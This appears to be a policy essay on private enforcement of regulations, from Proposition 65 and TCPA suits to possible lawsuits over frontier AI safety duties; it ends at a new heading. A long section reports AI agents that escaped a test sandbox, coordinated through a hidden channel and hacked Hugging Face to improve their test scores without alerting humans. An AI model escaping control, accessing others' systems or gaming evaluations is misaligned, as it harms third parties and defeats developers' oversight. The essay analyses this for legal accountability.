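California's voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm (California State Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026)). The state agency in charge, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), has set more than 300 exposure levels below which businesses don't have to warn anyone, according to an article on JD Supra. The level for lead's reproductive effects is 0.5 micrograms a day, which an environmental group challenged in a case reported by FindLaw.

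The levels for carcinogens are based on a general definition, under which an exposure poses "no significant risk" if it would cause at most one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed over a 70-year lifetime (Justia's *California Code of Regulations*). If the agency has not set a level for a chemical, the business has to warn or show that the exposure it causes is low enough (OEHHA's *What if there is no safe harbor level?*). The business bears the burden of proof whether or not the agency has set a level. If a plaintiff has a jar of spice tested and the laboratory finds lead, the company has to prove that the amount is low enough not to need a warning.

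As in water pollution cases, the private enforcer must give 60 days' notice and can't sue if officials are already diligently prosecuting the violation. It must also certify that it has consulted someone with relevant expertise. The maximum penalty is $2,500 a day for each violation. Under the statutory text reproduced by LegalFix, the enforcer keeps 25% of the penalty and the state gets the rest.

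Private enforcers of California's Proposition 65 sent 4,142 notices in 2023 and 5,398 in 2024, and only about 40 enforcers sent the 2024 notices, according to the National Law Review. They sent over 5,000 in 2025 (National Law Review's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026)) and over 2,600 in 2026 by the middle of the year (Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026)).

The California Attorney General reported 898 private settlements for 2019, worth $29.8 million. Lawyers received 76% of this in fees and costs, and 18% went to civil penalties. The 2018 figures were similar, with 829 settlements and 77.5% going to fees. The average settlement in 2019 therefore paid about $25,000 to lawyers and $6,000 in penalties, of which the private enforcer's quarter would be about $1,500.

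The Attorney General's list of annual summaries stops at 2019. For later years, *Proposition 65* (2025), from CalChamber, a business group that wants to rein in the lawsuits, gives totals that it attributes to the Attorney General's office: $26.8 million in 2022, $50.2 million in 2023 and $101.5 million in 2024. A lawyer cited in FoodNavigator-USA's *Prop 65 cases spike post-pandemic with focus on heavy metals* (2024) gave a lower figure for 2023, $40.3 million. The exact amounts are uncertain, but the rise is large whichever 2023 figure is used.

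Fee awards can make a suit very profitable for the lawyer even when the plaintiff has almost nothing at stake. The litigation model omits this because it treats the plaintiff and its lawyer as one party. In one case, the Attorney General objected that a law firm had sent well over 300 similar notices about lead since 2020 and collected at least $7.08 million in fees and costs. The settlement took less than four months and used many template documents. The court agreed that the firm had not justified its fee, as LexBlog reports.

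Lawyers who receive most of a settlement's money as fees have little reason to care what else it achieves. A court approved a 2024 settlement with the tuna company Bumble Bee even though California's Attorney General objected that it let exposure to mercury increase without a warning. The Attorney General also unsuccessfully opposed a settlement over propane tanks whose warnings would never have reached consumers. In September 2026 the state changed the law to require judges to find that a settlement is in the public interest before approving it, and to let them approve the rest of a settlement while the parties argue about fees (CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026)).

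Businesses call many of these cases shakedowns. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2577* (2026) reports that some lawyers have abused the law, but that many of the suits concern real violations. The Attorney General also credits enforcement with reducing lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, children's jewellery and many other products (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577* (2026)). He made this claim while sponsoring a bill to improve the system and didn't quantify the benefit, so it's hard to say whether the reductions justified the cost.

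CalChamber also complains that companies put warnings on products that pose little or no risk. This is predictable, because a missing warning can cost a company tens of thousands of dollars and an unnecessary one costs a few cents. Shoppers then learn to ignore the labels, including the important ones.

A clear rule can also rest on weak science. A federal court ruled in 2025 that California could not require cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms in baked and fried foods such as bread and potato chips, because scientists had not reached consensus on the danger. The court barred the Attorney General and every private enforcer from demanding the warnings, and the state appealed (National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 "Wrapped"* (2026)). In 2025 private enforcers also filed over 100 lawsuits about diethanolamine, a chemical in cosmetics. The following June, the Attorney General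 conceded that compulsory cancer warnings for it violated the First Amendment, according to Greenberg Traurig. The private enforcers had no reason to wait for the constitutional question to be settled, as a public official could have done.

Even a numeric limit can be disputed. Dozens of pending cases about cadmium depend on whether a company may average a person's exposure over time. If someone eats a contaminated snack once a week, their average daily exposure could be below the limit even though their exposure on the day they eat it is far above it.

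### Fixed damages for calls and fingerprints

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 federal law, restricts automated calls and texts to people who have not agreed to receive them. Recipients can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. They do not have to prove any loss, and the evidence is usually on their own phones.

A $500 claim wouldn't cover a lawyer's fees, and the TCPA doesn't make a losing caller pay them. Lawyers who want to earn much from the law therefore bring class actions on behalf of thousands of recipients, as the National Law Review's *Numbers Don't Lie* (2025) points out. At $500 per text, a company that sent 100,000 unlawful texts would owe at least $50 million. TCPAWorld's *Midyear Litigation Report* (2025), published for companies that face these suits, claims that potential exposure commonly runs into billions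 and that many defendants have gone bankrupt. A defence lawyer has an interest in making the danger sound serious, but the arithmetic behind the potential exposure is correct.

Sources disagree about the number of suits. *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026), from CompliancePoint, a company that sells compliance services, counts 1,641 cases in 2024 and 2,628 in 2025. The National Law Review's *TCPA Class Action Filings Explode* (2025) gives 2,788 for 2024 alone. Class actions seem to be growing quickly. The National Law Review's *TCPA Avalanche*, published in December 2025, counts 1,807 for 2025, against 915 a year earlier. In April 2026 plaintiffs filed 330 TCPA suits, 255 of them class actions, according to figures relayed by ActiveProspect.

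The basic $500 award has not changed since 1991, so a larger reward per call can't explain the increase. The supply of experienced plaintiffs may explain part of it. CompliancePoint found that 1,363 people filed their first TCPA case in 2025 and 277 of them went on to file repeatedly. The scope of the duty also matters. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowly defined the automatic dialling equipment that the law covers, and a lull in litigation followed (Goodwin's *Consumer Financial Services* (2026)).

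Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, shows how fixed damages can go wrong. It requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting their fingerprint or face scan. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. For years, few people sued. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case about a boy's thumbprint at a Six Flags amusement park, that plaintiffs could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Filings then rose to hundreds a year.

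In 2023 the same court ruled that White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned their fingerprints to use its computers, had broken the law once per scan rather than once per worker. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former workers, none of whom had to show that the scans had harmed them. The court acknowledged the concern about ruinous damages and suggested that the legislature look at it.

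In August 2024, the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. At $5,000 each, White Castle's 9,500 workers could then have claimed at most $47.5 million for that kind of violation. The duty to get consent before taking a fingerprint was as clear as before, but the most workers could claim had fallen by more than 99%.

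### What clarity explains

| Law | Clarity of the duty | Source of evidence | Reward to the plaintiff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | High for numeric limits, lower for narrative ones | The polluter's own public reports | Court order and legal costs; penalties go to the Treasury | Hundreds of notices a year across environmental laws; useful additional enforcement, with some template claims |
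| Proposition 65 | High where a numeric level exists, though parties dispute how to measure exposure | A laboratory test of a product | 25% of penalties, plus legal fees | About 5,000 notices a year from a few dozen enforcers; safer products, but also high fees and needless warnings |
| TCPA | Fairly high, after long disputes over which equipment the law covers | The recipient's phone | $500 to $1,500 per violation | Thousands of suits a year, mostly class actions |
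| Illinois biometric law | High for consent; unclear until 2023 how to count violations | The plaintiff's own experience of the scan | $1,000 or $5,000, plus legal fees | Few suits at first, then hundreds a year; the legislature cut the damages in 2024 |

These laws differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show how much any single feature matters. Changes within one law are more informative, and they show that a clear rule can go largely unused for a decade or more. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, have been on the Proposition 65 list since the 1980s. Nobody sent a notice about them until August 2025, and enforcers then sent about 60 in 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. The Illinois consent rule was also clear for about a decade before many people used it.

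The clarity of the legal rule probably does explain why these cases are so cheap to bring, and in this respect the record supports the economic theory. A lawyer can put a new company's name and a new test result into a template because the legal question stays the same. The average Proposition 65 settlement is about $33,000, so claims would hardly be worth bringing if each needed a trial about reasonable care.

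The reward explains more of the volume of litigation, and more of the excess. Penalties under the Clean Water Act go to the Treasury, and its private enforcers have been comparatively restrained. The largest waves of litigation have come under the other laws, which reward plaintiffs or their lawyers. This broadly fits the overenforcement theorem, although we can't tell from the filing counts how many suits would have been ideal.

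The source of evidence may matter more than either. In all of these settings, an ordinary outsider can get proof of a breach before suing, from a public database, a shop or their own phone. If water permits had the same numeric limits but the monitoring results were secret, the limits would be much harder to enforce, because an environmental group would have to sample the discharge itself or guess.

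### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

Private enforcers of Proposition 65 can learn the law once and use that knowledge against hundreds of defendants. Greenberg Traurig reports that two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over a single chemical, bisphenol S, which manufacturers use in receipt paper. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a law firm that learned to read their safety frameworks could not reuse that knowledge against nearly as many defendants. But one watchdog group can easily monitor all of them. The Midas Project and Encode already do some of this monitoring, which meets Gardner's condition that an interested group be present.

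Breaches of AI safety obligations would also vary more than breaches of pollution limits. A plant that exceeds its copper limit in March may do so again in April, and each violation can be proved the same way. A case about a model that deceives its developer in a new way, or about whether a model is autonomous, will need new evidence and experts each time. Publication duties are an exception, since they recur with every new model. But if a developer publishes a report a month late and then meets its deadlines, the violation is over, and a rule like the Clean Water Act's against suing for past violations would block the case.

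A few defendants can still face a very large number of identical claims if the plaintiffs are users. Suppose a developer with ten million paying subscribers makes a false statement about its safety testing, and the law entitles each subscriber to $500 for it. The developer would owe $5 billion, whereas the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. Illinois fixed its law only after 16 years and an estimate of $17 billion in damages, so a legislature that wanted fixed damages for AI would do well to decide at the start what counts as one violation and how much a defendant can owe in total.

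Developers report on themselves, as water polluters do, but outsiders can't request the incident reports that developers file in California. Polluters also report their results against a limit set by a regulator, whereas a developer may be reporting against a threshold that it chose and can change.

No regulator has set a numeric limit on how dangerous a model may be. Toxicologists can estimate how much harm a given dose of lead or a carcinogen does and derive a permitted level from that estimate. Researchers have no comparable way to convert a model's test score into a probability of catastrophe. If legislators picked a limit anyway, private enforcers would probably pursue violations as eagerly as they pursued diethanolamine claims, whether or not the limit was right.

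*San Francisco v. EPA* suggests a more modest option, specifying steps instead of results. A law could require a developer to run a named set of tests before release, let an outside evaluator repeat them and publish the scores, without setting a maximum score. A city can install every filter its permit requires and still have a dirty bay, and an outsider who confirmed that a developer had taken all these steps would likewise not know whether the model was safe.

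## What do the 2026 lawsuits over escaped AI agents show?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that work through a long task with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test environment from the internet, but hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By mid-November, nonprofits and two state attorneys general had asked courts to intervene.

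The incident is a good test of private enforcement because it lacked two of the usual obstacles. Outsiders could read a detailed account of what had gone wrong, and there was an obvious victim, although the victim did not bring any of these suits.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI announced its agents' breach of Hugging Face on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and METR, a research nonprofit, published an independent one. The two reports supplied much of the evidence for the first lawsuit over the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

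According to that complaint, OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers (automatic filters) that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. Some agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took offline the software the agents had compromised on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began within the week. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 joined the attack to get data that would help them score better on the test. Citing METR's report, the complaint alleges that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning but did not try to notify a human.

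OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought it was possibly the first incident of its kind.

### Who sued, and for what

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, brought the first suit over the hack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the suit appears to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and added the escaped agents to its case in September.

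| Suit | Legal ground | Injury claimed | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman (motion of 28 September) | Florida's consumer protection law; the underlying suit also alleges negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | Danger to Floridians | No new models without independent safeguards and approval; limits on how OpenAI offers and markets ChatGPT |
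| LASST v. OpenAI (29 September) | Unfair Competition Law (UCL), based partly on California's computer-access law | Dozens of hours of staff time | An order against unauthorised access and unfair practices; legal fees but no damages |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division (12 November) | UCL, citing public nuisance and other state policies | Resources diverted from other work | No development or release of models more capable than each company's current best |
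| California v. OpenAI (16 November) | UCL and public nuisance | Danger to the public and misleading statements | Changes to OpenAI's practices, its profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

No plaintiff has proved any of these allegations in court. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. No court had ruled on California's claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

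OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". It responded to Florida by saying that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It responded to California by saying that the state had singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. In the Public Citizen case, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

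Other suits against AI companies raise different issues. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, and AI users have brought a proposed antitrust class action (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### An old rule about other people's computers

LASST relied on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, a 1980s law that makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer system without permission. The Act lets the owner of the computers sue, but LASST didn't own any of the computers involved. It therefore sued under the UCL's "unlawful" ground, using the alleged breach of the Act as the basis for its claim.

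The old law is attractive because a plaintiff can establish most of the breach from a few facts that the defendant has published. OpenAI's report describes agents gaining administrator-level access to Hugging Face's systems, and nobody claims that Hugging Face agreed to this.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, would have been harder to use. The attack reportedly injured no one, so OpenAI could have said it had nothing to report. LASST might have answered that the agents had deceived their developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but would have needed experts to show this. LASST could also have alleged that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, but that would have started another argument about what the framework meant, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

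None of the four suits seems to rest on a breach of SB 53. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Bot Mutiny, Constantin and Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST is suing under the computer-access law and the UCL's ban on unfair practices. Florida is suing under Florida law.

The Public Citizen complaint comes closest. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits argue the five companies violated California's public policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. That policy may well come from SB 53, though the article doesn't name the Act. Even if it does, the nonprofits would be citing the statute as evidence of state policy, rather than alleging that a company missed one of its deadlines. The judge would still have to decide the open-ended question of whether the companies' conduct was unfair.

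California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has asked for $2,500 per violation, the maximum under the UCL, although he could have sued for SB 53's much larger penalties. He may have chosen the UCL because it is easier to use against misleading statements. SB 53's good-faith exemption doesn't apply to UCL claims, and Bonta doesn't have to show that a statement concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

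LASST's choice fits the theory that private plaintiffs prefer clear rules, but Public Citizen's doesn't. Public Citizen's coalition wants to stop the development of more capable models, and no clear rule forbids that, so it had to rely on broad ideas of unfairness and nuisance. A group that only wants a developer's agents to stay out of other people's computers can use a much simpler law.

The word "knowingly" makes even the old rule less clear than it looks. LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding a fact that one suspects. LASST can point out that OpenAI had switched off the classifiers and resumed testing two days after taking the compromised software offline. OpenAI could reply that it believed it had fixed the problem and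 never expected an attack on an outside company. A judge or jury would have to determine what particular employees knew in early July, and the published reports may not settle that.

The remedy is another difficulty. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. This mostly repeats existing law. Like San Francisco's rejected permit terms, the order would prohibit a bad result without listing the steps that would prevent it. OpenAI would risk contempt of court after another escape, a stronger threat than it faces now, but an outsider still could not check beforehand whether its testing was safe. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would give OpenAI and the rest of the industry a reason to change how they develop models.

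Public Citizen's proposed order would be much harder to apply because someone would have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than the old one, and a model could easily be better at mathematics but worse at writing. Florida's request avoids that comparison by requiring approval from an independent third party, but the court would need to decide who is qualified to give it.

### The bar on the "AI did it" defence

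Whatever the legal ground, a developer might respond that its agents acted on their own. OpenAI told nobody to attack Hugging Face, so it could try to argue that the agents were responsible rather than the company.

Since January 2026, California has barred the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, passed as AB 316 and now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. LASST and Public Citizen both rely on it.

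The rule removes only one argument, so the plaintiff must still prove everything else. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and whether it could have foreseen the harm. For example, a developer could argue that nobody would have expected an agent to escape from a careful test through an unknown flaw in another company's software. Bonta seems to have prepared for such an argument. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test, in a flawed environment, models that it knew were dangerous.

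The bar also leaves the dispute about knowledge open. OpenAI can't avoid liability by showing that an agent made the decision, but the computer-access law still applies only to someone who acted knowingly. A court would have to decide whether an agent can "know" something in the legal sense and, if it can, whether its knowledge counts as the company's. The passages that METR published would be very damaging if the court attributed the agents' reasoning to OpenAI, but LASST would have a harder case if the court considered only what employees knew.

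The wording also creates a problem for advocacy groups, because it applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST alleges that it lost staff time, which may be enough harm. OpenAI could answer that LASST's managers decided how to spend that time and that no AI system caused the loss.

### Can lost staff time count as an injury?

Standing is the weakest part of both nonprofit suits. Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some law firms used this to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

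LASST alleges that it lost "dozens of hours" of staff time, diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the hack. It had given three such briefings by the time it sued. The four nonprofits in the Public Citizen case also claim they had to divert resources from planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

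Both claims depend on *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2023. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging doctors in its network from sending patients to providers outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, estimated that its staff spent 200 to 250 hours advising members about the policy and writing a guide to it. Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing of its own.

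The court sided with the association. It reasoned that staff time has economic value, so an organisation that has to divert it has lost money or property. But the diversion counts only if the organisation was responding to conduct that threatened a genuine mission it already had. Time spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it doesn't count, which stops a group from creating standing just by hiring a lawyer.

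LASST has a plausible case under this test. Its mission is to make science and technology safer through legal advocacy, and a hack by hundreds of AI agents threatens that mission on any ordinary reading. Briefing regulators is also different from drafting a complaint. The decision doesn't require 200 hours, so a few dozen could be enough.

OpenAI has two good replies, though. First, explaining the law on AI incidents to officials may be LASST's normal work, in which case the hack didn't divert it from anything else. Second, LASST is a legal advocacy group that sued a few weeks after the technical report came out, so OpenAI could argue that the briefings and the lawsuit were parts of one campaign. The medical association could point to doctors who needed help with a policy that affected their patients, but LASST has no comparable members whose computers the agents attacked.

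Public Citizen and its partners may find it harder still to connect their loss to each defendant. They have to show that they lost resources because of an unlawful or unfair practice. If a group spent 500 hours campaigning about AI in general, a judge might reasonably ask how many of those hours were due to Meta and how many to Anthropic.

If the diverted-time argument succeeds, it could also help private plaintiffs satisfy the lost-money rule in UCL suits over SB 53. For example, a watchdog group whose mission is to inform the public about AI risk might spend 50 hours reconstructing what a missing transparency report should have contained. Under *Aetna*, it could argue that it lost the value of those hours. It would still need to persuade the court that SB 53 allows such a suit.

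Federal courts are stricter because the US Constitution limits them to plaintiffs with a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* in 2021. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court held by 5 votes to 4 that only these 1,853 people could claim damages over the false flags. No business had seen the errors in the other people's files, so the Court found that they had suffered no concrete harm, even though Congress had given consumers a right to sue.

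The decision limits what Congress could achieve with a private right of action for AI safety. If Congress passed a law that gave every American $500 when a developer reported an incident late, people whom the delay had not harmed still couldn't collect the money in federal court. Diverting staff time probably wouldn't give a nonprofit standing to sue there either. In 2024, in a case that anti-abortion doctors' groups brought over the regulation of an abortion pill, the Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a defendant's conduct.

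State courts don't have to follow the federal standing test, so both groups of nonprofits had good reason to file in San Francisco Superior Court. But a similar group in a state with stricter standing rules than California's might have nowhere to sue.

### The victim that did not sue

Hugging Face would have had none of these difficulties. The agents broke into its own systems, and California's computer-access law lets an owner who suffers a loss sue for damages, including the cost of checking what an intruder has altered. Owners generally have three years to sue, so Hugging Face could still bring a claim.

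Hugging Face's reasons for staying out of LASST's suit are not known. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the company did not immediately respond to questions about the case. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Hugging Face and OpenAI worked together to resolve the breach. In July, Delangue had argued that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively". A company that takes this view and still needs OpenAI's help to secure its systems might prefer not to sue, but this is a guess about Hugging Face's motives.

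If Hugging Face sued, it might also lose a useful business relationship or have to hand over embarrassing records about its own security. OpenAI could then settle by paying for the damage. The settlement might not change how OpenAI tests its models, because a victim has no obligation to negotiate for the public's safety.

LASST has the opposite incentives. It wants an order that would protect everyone, and because it asks for no damages, it has no financial reason to accept a quick payment. But it has to pay its lawyers unless it wins and the court awards fees, a risk few advocacy groups can afford to take often.

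### What the attorneys general can do

State officials don't need to have lost anything to sue. Florida's complaint of June 2026 states that the Attorney General's Office may enforce the state's consumer protection law in the public interest. The state's lawyers also argue that they have less to prove than a private party when they ask for an injunction before trial. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), they say they need only show that they are substantially likely to win, not that the state would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

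An attorney general can also demand documents before suing. Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his allegation that the company replied with little more than "publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer his detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

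If Bonta's account is right, even an official with subpoena powers had trouble finding out what happened. LASST has no such powers and can demand OpenAI's records only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The case could end before discovery if the court rules that LASST lacks standing. Until discovery, LASST has to rely on what OpenAI and METR chose to publish.

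The size of the possible penalty in California's case is uncertain. As with the fingerprint scans at White Castle, it could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount set for each one. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named as defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But Bonta also alleges misleading statements, and courts may count those differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, after counting a very large number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants as separate violations.

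Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the judge in California's suit could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards, and that discovery could produce a fuller account of the incident. Myrow, who covers lawsuits against technology companies, adds that the public will get this account only if the two sides don't settle before trial.

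## Can a rival developer enforce safety duties?

The nonprofits that sued over OpenAI's escaped agents had to present staff time as their injury. A rival developer could often point to lost sales. Suppose one company delays a model for six weeks and pays outside experts to test it. A competitor skips the tests, tells customers that it ran them, and signs up banks and hospitals that would otherwise have chosen the first company.

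Rivals also have the expertise and money to enforce safety duties. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published what they found. Few organisations outside the industry could have done this as well. A $1.5 million trial would be too expensive for most advocacy groups but a small expense for a company with billions in revenue. In the litigation model, a rival with $50 million at stake would sue even if it put its chance of winning at one in ten.

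The US Supreme Court similarly observed in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), a case about juice labels, that competitors know their market in detail and may recognize unfair practices sooner and more accurately than regulators do.

American law has no general rule that lets a company sue a competitor for being careless. A rival's main option is to sue for false advertising, which covers a developer's statements about safety but not its conduct.

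### False advertising under the Lanham Act

Congress passed the Lanham Act in 1946, mainly to protect trademarks, but section 43(a) also lets businesses sue over false advertising. Federal courts in California require the plaintiff to show five things:

1. The defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact about a product in commercial advertising.
2. The statement deceived a substantial part of its audience, or tended to.
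3. The deception was material, meaning that it was likely to influence what people bought.
4. The statement entered interstate commerce.
5. It injured the plaintiff, or was likely to, through lost sales or damage to its reputation.

A sales page might claim that "an independent laboratory tested this model for hacking ability before release". If no laboratory did, the claim is literally false, and courts will usually presume that it deceived people. If a laboratory tested only an earlier version, the claim is misleading rather than literally false, and the plaintiff would probably have to pay for a survey to show that customers misunderstood it. Interstate commerce is easy to prove for anything on the internet.

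A rival could find it harder to show that the statement is advertising. A sales page obviously counts, but a developer would argue that its safety framework doesn't, since California's SB 53 requires the company to publish it. The rival would have a better answer if the developer's sales staff had been sending the framework to hospitals as a reason to buy.

The statement also has to be specific enough to be false. In 1997 a federal appeals court let a competitor sue over the claim "50% Less Mowing" in grass seed advertising because it was measurable, but dismissed "Less is More" as puffery, vague praise that no reasonable buyer relies on. Safety claims divide into measurable claims and puffery in much the same way.

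| What the developer says | Can a rival sue? |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority" | Almost certainly not. This is puffery, and no evidence could show it to be false |
| "The safest AI model" | Probably not, unless the advertisement compares test results and so turns the boast into a factual claim |
| "An outside laboratory tested this model before release", when none did | Yes, if the claim won customers |
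| "Tests show that this model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" | Yes, if the tests don't support that conclusion |
| Nothing, although the law required a report | No, because there is no false statement |

So the Lanham Act could reinforce SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but it does little to enforce the deadlines and reporting duties. It also gives a cautious marketing department a reason to stay vague, as a developer already has when it writes its framework.

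Pizza Hut sued Papa John's, a competing pizza chain, over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A jury found for Pizza Hut, but an appeals court threw out the verdict in 2000. The court considered the slogan by itself to be puffery. Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough, which gave the slogan a more factual meaning, but Pizza Hut had no evidence that the comparison was material, meaning that it affected what people bought. Similarly, someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday may not care who tested it for bioweapons risk, but a bank that asks about testing in its purchasing questionnaire clearly does.

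A successful plaintiff can get a court order to stop the advertising, and the court can award the defendant's profits and up to three times the plaintiff's damages. Courts award legal fees only in exceptional cases.

### Who may sue after *Lexmark*

Lexmark sold printers and toner cartridges. Static Control made microchips that other companies needed to refurbish used Lexmark cartridges, and it alleged that Lexmark had falsely told those companies that using the chips was illegal. Lexmark argued that Static Control had no right to sue because the two firms didn't compete directly.

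In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a plaintiff suing for false advertising under the Lanham Act needs an injury to a commercial interest in its reputation or sales. The injury must flow directly from the deception, usually because deceived customers took their business elsewhere. Customers who bought a disappointing product can't sue under the Act, even if they are businesses themselves.

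A rival developer easily has the right kind of interest. A testing laboratory might too, if a developer falsely claimed its endorsement. The direct-link requirement is harder to meet. In the example of the six-week delay, the careful company lost customers because its competitor lied about testing. If the competitor had said nothing about testing and released its model earlier, the careful company might have lost the same customers, but it would have no claim because no false statement caused the loss. If there are several developers in the market, the plaintiff also has to show that the deceived customers would otherwise have chosen it.

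The enforcement clauses in the state AI laws shouldn't block a rival's false advertising suit. In *POM Wonderful*, Coca-Cola argued that its label complied with federal food rules, which private parties can't enforce. The Supreme Court let POM sue because false advertising law protects competitors, while the food rules protect health. A claim like "we fully comply with SB 53" would be riskier to challenge, because the judge would first have to decide whether the developer had broken SB 53. Some courts refuse to decide such questions when lawmakers have left them to a public agency.

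California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) might let rivals sue over conduct as well. In 2013 a state appeals court allowed a lawyer to sue a company that he accused of practising law without a licence. He had never dealt with the company, but he alleged that he had lost business and had to cut his prices to compete with it. A developer that lost customers because a competitor skipped a duty under SB 53 could make the same argument. That would satisfy the UCL's requirement that a plaintiff has lost money, but the developer would still have to persuade the court that SB 53 permits UCL suits.

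### A cheaper route for advertising disputes

A rival that only wants a false claim taken down can go to the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's own complaints body. The challenger pays a fee, which is tens of thousands of dollars for a large company, and both sides send in written arguments. The NAD's lawyers then publish a decision, usually within months. A faster track for simple questions takes about 20 working days.

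The NAD also puts the burden of proof on the advertiser, which has to show that it had a reasonable basis for its claim, whereas in court the rival has to prove that the claim is false. This matters a lot for safety claims, because the evidence is usually in the developer's files. A company that advertised "rigorous independent testing" would have to produce the tests, although it could give confidential material to the NAD without showing it to the rival.

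In April 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD) recommended that Apple stop advertising some of its AI features as "available now" when several had not launched. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it. The NAD opened the case itself, but a competitor could have brought it.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) can't award damages or force anyone to take part. If a company refuses, the NAD can refer the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, which may or may not act. Most companies comply. A developer might well get a rival to change one sentence on a sales page this way, but the rival would not have to do any more testing.

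### Germany lets competitors sue over conduct

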